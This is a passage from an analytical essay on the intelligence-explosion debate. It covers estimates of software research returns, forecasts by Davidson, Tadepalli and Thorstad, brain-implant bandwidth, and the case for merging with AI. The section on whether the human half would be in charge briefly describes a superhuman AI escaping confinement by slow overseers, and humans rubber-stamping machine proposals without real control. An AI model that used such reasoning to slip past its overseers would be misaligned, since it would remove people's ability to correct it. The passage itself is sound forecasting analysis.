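At r = 1 growth is exponential. Above 1 it is hyperbolic, so the doubling times have a finite sum. For r = 2 the sum is

6 + 4.2 + 3 + 2.1 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 20.5 months.

The threshold at r = 1 also follows from the rate of growth. If S = C^r and C grows in proportion to S, then

dS/dt is proportional to S^(2 − 1/r),

and the exponent is above 1 exactly when r is. (Some papers, including *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, use the letter r for this exponent, which is a different number except when both equal 1.)

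The formula also shows how much some older arguments assumed. In Yudkowsky's four-year sum of 1996, each doubling takes half as long as the last. That requires 2^((1 − r)/r) to equal a half, which happens only if r is infinite. So he assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of research.

With a more modest r, hyperbolic growth looks much like exponential growth for a long time. At r = 1.2, the first five doublings take 24 months, compared with 30 under exponential growth. The two would be hard to tell apart in noisy data at that stage, although on paper the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity about two and a half years later.

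Duplicated work would reduce the acceleration further. In the formula, a thousand researchers get as much done in a day as one does in a thousand days. Davidson and Houlden correct for this, and for the need for compute as well as labour, by multiplying the exponent (1 − r)/r by a number p. Under their median assumptions, p is 0.3. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but at r = 2 each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last instead of 71 percent. If the first doubling takes six months, the idealised total time for all the doublings rises from 20 months to about five years.

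No real process would complete any of these sums. At r = 2, without the correction, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours and bring the total gain to a millionfold. Leading developers currently spend months training a new model, and signals take time to cross a chip. A fixed set of chips can also run only a finite number of different programs, one of which must be the best. As software approaches that limit, r must fall towards zero.

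In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the length of one round of self-improvement the *generation time*. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it has any minimum, whether a month or a minute, no singularity in the mathematical sense can happen.

That is only partly reassuring, because growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round adds the square of a system's current ability to that ability, a rule that would produce a hyperbola if applied continuously. A system that starts at 1 then goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. Its ability never becomes infinite, but few people would care about the difference. Ord argues that, once the rounds are taken into account, growth of this kind is the normal form of faster-than-exponential progress and a true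 singularity is much rarer.

How far the process would go before slowing depends on how much software could still improve once AI research is fully automated. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ computational operations, and that training the first AI able to replace researchers might take 10²⁸. AI could therefore improve 10,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as people do. It could then surpass them, because nobody lives long enough to read everything relevant to AI research and most of what people hear is no use for it. In all, they estimate that software could improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ after that first AI, though they say much of this is guesswork.

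Their model lowers r by the same amount with each doubling until r reaches zero at the limit, so acceleration ends early if r starts close to 1. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. If it starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for nearly three-quarters of them.

### How researchers have estimated r

While people still do most of the research, r can be estimated from historical data. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson give a rough example using algorithms in general, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The median type of algorithm became about 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year.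 That makes r about 4, though they advise readers to treat this estimate especially cautiously.

The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Its best data is on Stockfish, a chess program that anyone can help to improve. Volunteers test each proposed change, so there is a record of both the effort and the resulting gain in playing strength. Epoch converted the gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and found an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that progress in chess programming would slow down, but it is too uncertain to rule out a value above 1.

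For four other kinds of software, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing on the subject, so each estimate in effect comes from a single data point. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, later applied a similar method to language models, which matter most here because AI systems that do research in the near future will probably be built on them. The table gives the main results, with 90 or 95 percent intervals where the studies report them.

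| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | | Epoch AI |

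All but one of the central estimates are above 1. Epoch AI puts r for the whole American economy at about 0.25. Software research has therefore yielded unusually high returns, and it might plausibly sustain itself. But Epoch gives most weight to chess, the one case below 1, and concludes that the data are not strong evidence for a software-only explosion.

Several of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The loop depends on software that takes less computing power to run, so that more AI researchers can run on the same chips. The image-recognition figures measure how much less computing power it took to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much less data a system needed.

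The counts of research effort are no more reliable. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language, but today's language models rely on "residual connections", a technique that came largely from work on images. When they used OpenAI's staff and compute instead, they left out what the company had learned from universities. Effort in universities has probably grown more slowly than in companies, so including it would raise r. The OpenAI figures give an r slightly below 1, about half the value from the paper count for the same technology.

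The formula may also fail for an intelligence explosion. Economists designed it for whole economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply that number many times over within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that with enough researchers the formula predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. No number of brilliant people could achieve that, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers different compute budgets at random and comparing what they invent.

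### From the raw estimates to a forecast

Eth and Davidson roughly double the raw figures to account for improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps double them again because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. This gives an r between 1 and 4. They then reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute every year and they assume the automated ones would not. The second range applies to their scenario, though people sometimes quote the first.

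Davidson and Houlden show each step of a similar calculation, starting from Epoch's figure for image recognition.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines with easy gains to find | 1.7 |
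| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The individual adjustments are larger than the gap between the final figure and 1, so the conclusion depends on judgements that could easily have been different. Without the two upward adjustments, but with the next two downward ones, r would be about 0.6.

The first adjustment is the hardest to check. It converts gains in researchers' ability into an equivalent increase in their number. A gain in ability counts as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency was worth about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Ord says that models which count only efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence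 explosion. He regards them as something like a lower bound, because automated researchers could also choose to make themselves more intelligent. The conversion is an attempt to account for that option without a measure of intelligence.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli rejects the idea of an exchange rate because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model splits the returns into efficiency and capability. *Efficiency* is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already perform. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

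An explosion then needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth from the decline in the computation models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, combined with three older estimates based on training. Together these give a growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold each year. Research staff at leading companies grew at 0.86 a year on the same scale, so the estimated returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

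To measure capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. He estimates the returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This is a lot to infer from 96 test tasks, which have to represent all of AI research.

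Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. It has the lower returns in 80 percent of the 200,000 combinations of inputs that Tadepalli drew at random from plausible ranges. It is also what researchers know least about. Estimates of its growth rate in his four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. With the same growth in staff, the lowest estimate would mean returns of 0.1, and the loop would quickly fizzle out. The highest would mean returns of 1.4, and the loop would accelerate. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing.

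He lists other weaknesses himself. The figures for staff and for efficiency cover different periods. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which may be one of the biggest obstacles. It also treats superhuman judgement about what to research only as greater efficiency, so it can't represent an explosion driven by that judgement.

### How likely an explosion is

Eth and Davidson hesitantly put the chance of a software-only explosion between 30 and 60 percent once AI can do all the research, assuming hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows the process. They say the chance is higher if full automation comes soon, because r will have had less time to fall, and higher still if companies keep adding chips.

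Davidson and Houlden think it about 60 percent likely that progress would at first accelerate after AI research is automated. They give about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would produce more than ten. For comparison, developers took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically new way of building AI.

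Both conditions for an explosion hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not a probability, because it only counts combinations of inputs drawn from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

The similarity of these figures is weaker support than it looks. The three studies share some of their data, and a wide range centred near 1 will always have about half its weight above 1, so a figure near one half mostly reflects how little anyone knows about r. Davidson and Houlden spread their estimate of r evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.4 and 3.6. That puts 58 percent of it above 1, so their 60 percent figure adds little information beyond that range.

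The estimates count against confidence in either direction. Good's "unquestionably" is not justified, since values of r well below 1 fit the evidence. Sceptics can't dismiss the loop on the grounds that ideas get harder to find, because all these calculations already allow for that. Limited compute for experiments and the time needed to train new models could still stop an explosion even if the calculated r is above 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved moderately towards expecting an explosion after new measurements at the AI company Anthropic, but he still thinks it could go either way.

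## The hope that people will merge with their machines

Some writers expect people to merge with the machines, so that whatever comes out of the singularity is partly human. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence combine people and computers: large computer networks together with their users, and very close links between a person and a computer. He called this approach Intelligence Amplification, or IA.

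Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Improving a human mind should be easier than figuring out what a mind is and then building one from scratch. He counted ordinary computer use as amplification, and guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He suggested projects including chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, software that both guides its user and takes guidance, and direct links to the brain.

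People often remember intelligence amplification (IA) as the safe option too. Vinge had hoped it would be, but concluded that he couldn't show that it was. Amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", he wrote, because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

His claim that IA would be easier has not held up so far. He assumed that engineers would have to understand a mind before they could build one. The developers of language models avoided this requirement by training the models on text that people had written, and separate machine minds advanced much faster than amplified human ones.

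### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, made merging the centre of his forecast. His *law of accelerating returns*, from a 2001 essay of that name, holds that technology speeds up because people use the products of each stage to create the next. When one method runs out, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. In the essay's mathematical model, knowledge W grows in proportion both to itself and to the resources N that people spend on computing, and N also grows exponentially:

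dW/dt = kNW, with N = e^(ct), which gives ln W = (k/c)(e^(ct) − 1) if W starts at 1.

The logarithm of W grows exponentially, so Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a point where the formula breaks down.

Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029, and he expects the singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted that people would multiply their own intelligence a millionfold by 2045 by merging with AI. Robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to computers elsewhere.

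The 2029 forecast has three years left and now looks fairly ordinary. Cheaper hardware alone would not be enough to fulfill the 2045 forecast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has recently grown by a factor of 1.5 a year. At that rate, it would grow about 2,200-fold between 2026 and 2045. For a millionfold gain, higher spending and better algorithms would have to contribute another factor of about 450. The forecast about merging is the most doubtful. Nobody has put a working robot of this kind into a human brain, and the implants with the highest data rates still require a hole in the skull.

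### The founders' case for merging

Sam Altman, already involved with OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that merging "is probably our best-case scenario". His essay *The Merge* argues that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first, and that two species which both want to be dominant will come into conflict. It concludes that humans and AI should become one team, because otherwise people may be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing more to do. Altman wrote that the merge could involve electrodes in the brain, or that people could "just become really close friends with a chatbot".

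This argument rests on a weak assumption, that connecting people to machines would put them on the same side. Altman's two species fight because they want incompatible things, and a better connection doesn't change what either wants. Countries that can communicate easily still go to war. Merging would remove the conflict only if the machine half already cared about the human half, and getting machines to care about people is the problem the merge was supposed to solve.

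Altman has kept the idea but now describes it more gently. "The merge happens slowly," he wrote in a June 2025 post quoted by TechRadar. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", which The Nation (2026) contrasts with his earlier view that humanity would not exist for long in its current form. He also has a financial interest in the idea. OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own brain-interface company, in January 2026, according to the blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (dataojitori, 2026). The investment is evidence that Altman means what he says, but it doesn't show that the company has a working device.

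Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, told a conference in Dubai in February 2017 that computers exchange about a trillion bits a second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. He said a faster link to the brain might let people keep control of AI and remain of some use alongside it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more broadly that it is hard to see how people will keep their "collective grasp on the world" without new technologies, one of which will be a faster fusion with machines.

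Musk's version is the easier to check, because it depends on a quantity that researchers measure.

### What brain implants can do in 2026

A *brain-computer interface* is a device that reads signals from the brain, or writes to it, so that a person can exchange information with a machine. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive one from Neuralink. Ashlee Vance describes the operation in a magazine story also called *The Merge*. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Software turns the signals into cursor movements.

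Arbaugh's implant carries his intentions out to a computer, but an AI's output still reaches him through his eyes and ears. Vance therefore overstates the connection when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

Brain implants already help some people who can't move or speak. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that participants in Neuralink's trials control computers, phones and robotic limbs. At the University of California, Davis, researchers gave Casey Harrell, who has the motor neuron disease ALS, an implant that decodes speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has used it at home for two years without researchers present, has produced two million words and works full time. The accuracy figure in the title comes from controlled tests. In September 2026, the first person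 with an implant from another company, Paradromics, chose her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren (Paradromics, 2026).

The usual score for controlling a cursor comes from a grid of N squares, in which the user has to select the one that lights up:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time in seconds.

A correct selection on a grid of 900 squares carries just under 10 bits, so a score of 10 bits per second means about one correct click a second. English carries roughly one bit per letter by Claude Shannon's old estimate, so a five-letter word carries about 5 bits.

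Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* summarises the early benchmark for the first measure, a 2017 Stanford study with three volunteers. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives Arbaugh's best score, and Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* (2026) covers the record Neuralink announced in October 2026. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people in the BrainGate research programme who typed by thought. The table compares these results with figures for unaided people and a computer network.

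| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing by thought, BrainGate (up to 22 words a minute) | about 1.8 |
| Cursor, Stanford, 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Decoded speech, UC Davis (56 words a minute) | about 4.7 |
| Cursor, Arbaugh, July 2024 | 9.51 |
| Cursor, Neuralink record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Fast typist (120 words a minute) | about 10 |
| Ordinary speech (150 words a minute) | about 12.5 |
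| One fast network link in an AI data centre | 400,000,000,000 |

The comparison is rough because, as Antipov notes, laboratories use different tasks, and because the figures for words depend on my conversion from Shannon's estimate. Still, the best implants are roughly as fast as a healthy hand on a mouse, but they don't let people send information faster than they already could.

Better electrodes could speed up the connection. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) report in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* that the Paradromics device reached that rate in a preclinical test, not in people. They estimate that electrodes on the surface of the brain reach only about 10 bits a second and devices inside blood vessels about 1, so the high rates need the most invasive surgery.

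Even a perfect set of electrodes may not help much, because the brain may be the bottleneck. Paradromics cites an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people's behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. The senses take in far more, but people consciously handle about one thing at a time. If that is right, the limit Musk blames on the thumbs is in the brain. Paradromics puts the rate needed to coordinate the body's joints at 465 bits a second, so a faster implant could greatly help someone move a robotic arm, but it wouldn't necessarily help them make decisions faster.

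The data-centre figure also calls for caution, because most of that traffic is nothing like a decision. In conversation, the gap is modest. At ten words a second, the rate Eth and Davidson assume, one copy of an AI model produces about 50 bits a second, four times the rate of speech. The gap is large when machines transfer data to each other. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would cross that link in 20 seconds, and the receiving computer would then have every skill the model has. At 10 bits a second, the same transfer would take about 25,000 years.

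### Software improves faster than surgery

The record cursor score of 11.32 came 27 months after Arbaugh's 9.51 and is 19 percent higher. In 2024 Musk had forecast improvements "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". Over the same 27 months, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would have doubled about six times on METR's trend, a gain of more than seventyfold. The cursor scores come from particular people on their best days, so 19 percent is not a precise rate of progress, but no reasonable correction would close the gap between the two gains.

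The number of implants has grown slowly too. In January 2025 Neuralink had two registered US studies, planned for five and three patients (Fortune, 2025). Investors had seen a plan for 38 implants by the end of that year and 117 by the end of 2026, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*. The actual total at the end of 2025 was 19. Seven of the 19 were implanted at one London hospital between October and December, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, so the pace picked up. By November 2026 the company had more than 30 participants.

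That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, and Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that even a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval. Neuralink plans to look into voluntary enhancement implants for healthy people once the technology has proved consistently safe in patients, according to Contrary Research.

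Some of the delay in developing brain implants is hard to shorten, because engineers cannot learn in six months whether an implant will last four years. In October 2026, Paradromics announced that its electrodes had recorded stably for more than four years in two sheep. Manufacturing is another limit. Musk has promised "high-volume" production, which the head of a competitor, speaking to The Debrief, took to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising toward the low thousands. Even at 10,000 a year, reaching a million people would take a century, whereas a developer can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of users in a day.

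An implant's software does improve quickly. After Neuralink trained a model on 50,000 hours of brain recordings, some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. *From Brain Waves to Words* (June 2026) describes Meta's work on decoders that don't require surgery. Without surgery, the problem of scale would largely disappear, although the limit of about 10 bits a second might remain.

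Believers in merging can also reply that superintelligent AI might design far better interfaces, perhaps Kurzweil's tiny robots. But people would then have to get through the arrival of superintelligence unmerged. So merging could not be what makes the superintelligence safe, which was the purpose of Altman's and Musk's proposals, though it could still be a good use of one that is already safe.

### Whether the human half would be in charge

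Even if the interface existed, the machine half of a merged person would think much faster than the human half. Vinge considered a similar gap in a thought experiment about plans to lock away a superhuman AI. If you were shut in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way out over some years of your own time. A merged person would be in the position of those masters. At that ratio, one second of human hesitation would give the machine half more than eleven days to think.

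Current systems already have this problem on a smaller scale. By Eth and Davidson's figures, a leading company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its model, and each writes ten words in the time a person reads about four. Reading everything they write would take more than twice as many people as there are copies, all reading without a break. In practice, the human partner reads summaries that the machine writes.

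A person can approve a proposal with one bit of information, though understanding it may take days. Someone limited to 10 bits a second could therefore approve several proposals every second without being in control of any of them, and would not notice that they lacked control.

A slow human could still steer a fast machine if the machine were as honest and cooperative as a good employee. The owner of a large company can direct thousands of people with a few sentences a week, because they try to do what the owner wants and tell the owner when something goes wrong. Control therefore depends less on bandwidth than Musk suggests, and more on the machine's goals.

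The human half may also contribute too little for anyone to keep it. Chess was one of Vinge's own test cases, and early results supported him. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom adds anything. Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results where the person was better than the AI and worsened results where the AI was better.

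If human partners continue to slow machines down, competition will discourage merging. Vinge argued that any built-in rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestrained one, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. Such a partner is a restraint of the same kind. A firm or an army that removed its human partners would have an advantage over one that kept them, unless the law required everyone to keep them.

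### The merge that needs no surgery

Altman's other form of merging, friendship with a chatbot, requires no surgery. In 2017 he thought something like it had already begun, with phones directing what people did and search engines determining what they thought. More than a billion people now use AI, so its effect on their abilities can be observed.

The most worrying result concerns experts. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was observational,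 so something else that changed in the clinics may explain the drop, but a drop of a fifth in so short a time is large.

In a randomised experiment on learning, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group had not completed the tasks significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things retained a good deal more of what they had learned than those who only had it write the code.

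People can safely hand some skills over to machines for good, but checking the machine isn't one of them. Someone who welcomes the merge can answer both findings by pointing out that few people mind being worse at long division because they have calculators, and that a doctor who always has the AI doesn't need to manage without it. But the gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a human partner most needs to do more than approve the machine's work. Each study was small or short, and neither followed people for years, so how far the loss goes is unknown.

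Altman and Musk have both since supported slowing AI down, but worry about its pace is different from worry about integration. The frankest statement of the second worry is in Altman's own essay recommending the merge. He describes becoming "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to fight it, and finding it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him towards. He says these algorithms optimise for whatever their creators tell them to. In a footnote he remembers having an attention span, says that he is angry and unhappy more often, and predicts that "attention hacking" will be this generation's sugar epidemic. He doesn't explain why a closer connection to such systems would go better.

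Vinge was uneasy about what would be left of the person. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, or it will end up repeating itself like a tape loop. He wondered what "fellow-feeling" a mind that had grown enough could have with the person it used to be. He also thought that ideas of good and evil worked out for separate individuals would no longer fit minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves. He could see this as the happiest future he could imagine, but also as one much like his worst case.

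## The case against an intelligence explosion

The estimates of r make a software explosion roughly as likely as not. Many sceptics think even those odds are too high, and the philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that intelligence would then grow as fast, and for as long, as the singularity hypothesis requires. On those grounds he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

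### The burden of proof

The singularity hypothesis says that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and says that its supporters need correspondingly strong evidence. Showing that physics permits such growth, or that nothing rules it out, isn't enough. Many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

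How extraordinary the claim looks depends on the comparison. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, points to work by David Roodman (2020) suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. On that view, another acceleration would continue the existing pattern. The reply doesn't settle much, because world population also grew hyperbolically for a time and then stopped doing so. Still, the size of the claim alone doesn't determine its prior probability, and a claim about a few years of unusually fast progress needs much less evidence than a claim about mice.

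### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. People catch the easy fish first, and the later ones take longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth.

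The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists examined it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measure research productivity as the growth rate of what researchers are improving, divided by the research effort. For chips, it fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed 18 times as much effort to keep the doublings on schedule.

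Thorstad allows that AI researchers would be better than humans at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, and that the difficulty of doing so is one reason human research slows down. But he says that easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them, and that even a small decline in productivity adds up over many cycles of self-improvement.

All of this can be true without preventing an explosion. Eth and Davidson build diminishing returns into their model, and r measures how severe they are. The Moore's law figures show how much difference that makes. Over those 43 years, the transistor count doubled about 21.5 times, a gain of roughly three millionfold, for an 18-fold increase in effort. So

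r = (21.5 × ln 2) / ln 18 ≈ 5.

Moore's law, the best-known case of falling research productivity, has returns about five times the threshold for an explosion. Each doubling of the transistor count took about 14 percent more research work than the one before. If the research workforce had doubled every time the transistor count did, each doubling would have taken 57 percent as long as the last.

The growth in transistor counts didn't set off an intelligence explosion because transistors don't do research by themselves and the supply of engineers doesn't double every two years. But AI that does research adds to its own workforce with each success.

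An r of 5 for chips is weak evidence about r for AI software, where the central estimates run from 0.83 to 3.5 before any adjustments. The effort figure may also leave out some of what better design software contributed, which would make the true r for chips lower. But research productivity can fall whether r is above or below 1, and Thorstad's examples don't show which is true of AI.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

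A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose that a share f of the work speeds up by a factor s and the rest doesn't speed up at all. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If AI does nine-tenths of the work a thousand times faster and the rest is no faster, the whole process goes 9.9 times as fast, and speeding up the AI's share further will never bring it past ten. Thorstad expects the slow parts to include mining, building factories and supplying energy. He also thinks some well-studied algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

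The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects human work to limit the pace of AI research. In September 2026 he wrote that many software companies now have AI write nearly all of their code but ship products only moderately faster, and that it is unclear how much their users have gained. He predicts the same for AI research, where he expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would be left with the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He also thinks AI could narrow the range of ideas, because everybody would be consulting the same few models.

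Thorstad says both that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth and that it is enough to halt an explosion. The formula supports both claims, but on different timescales. If a bottleneck caps the speed-up at tenfold, the acceleration ends, so there is no explosion in his sense, but a decade of progress would still fit into a year. Narayanan's prediction is about a period in which AI can't do the work between the tasks. Eth and Davidson's argument applies once it can, so they and Narayanan disagree mainly about whether AI will ever be able to do that work.

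A research note from METR (2026), by two researchers, lists the main possible bottlenecks to an intelligence explosion. Progress might run short of data, or of computing power for training, for experiments or for running the models. AI might also become good at designing algorithms, or at research and development, without that skill spreading to anything else. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Their uncertainty reflects how little anyone knows and doesn't show that the bottlenecks are weak.

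Physical limits are bottlenecks that nobody can remove. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy goes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad says most forecasters think Moore's law will end this decade or has already ended. Walsh suggests that intelligence may also have limits that physics alone wouldn't reveal. He compares them to Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships that researchers inferred from the size of the human brain. He sees no reason to think people are close to such a limit, but little reason to think it is far above them either.

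Walsh also points to limits on computation that mathematicians have proved. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponentially improving computers can't keep up, and others can't be solved by any computer.

Physical and mathematical limits exist, but they may be far away. Human brains run on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than one rack of AI chips uses. A software explosion would run on chips that companies already own, so it wouldn't need smaller transistors. The mathematical limits apply to people too, so a machine could fail on the worst cases of a scheduling problem and still be far better at scheduling than any person.

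### Exponential computing, linear performance

Thorstad's main objection is that computing power has grown much faster than the intelligence it produces. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, which found that in each field performance had grown only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

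A post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, similarly argues that the things people care about get steadily harder to improve, which is why computers have improved ten-billion-fold without making people ten billion times happier. It adds that if returns diminished as they do in chess, self-improvement would be barely faster than linear.

Chess is a strange choice of example, though, because its rating scale is logarithmic. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score exceeds the weaker's by a factor of

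10^(d/400).

A program that gains 400 Elo points every few years makes linear progress on the Elo scale. But each version beats the previous one by ten to one, and the fifth upgrade would beat the original by 100,000 to one. Whether to call this linear or exponential progress is a matter of taste. Walsh uses the same point about scales against people who predict exponential growth, but it applies equally to people who report linear growth.

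In a feedback loop, it is more useful to measure each gain by how much research labour it supplies. Epoch AI's r of 0.83 for chess uses a conversion of this kind, so chess, the standard example of disappointing, linear progress, falls only slightly below the threshold.

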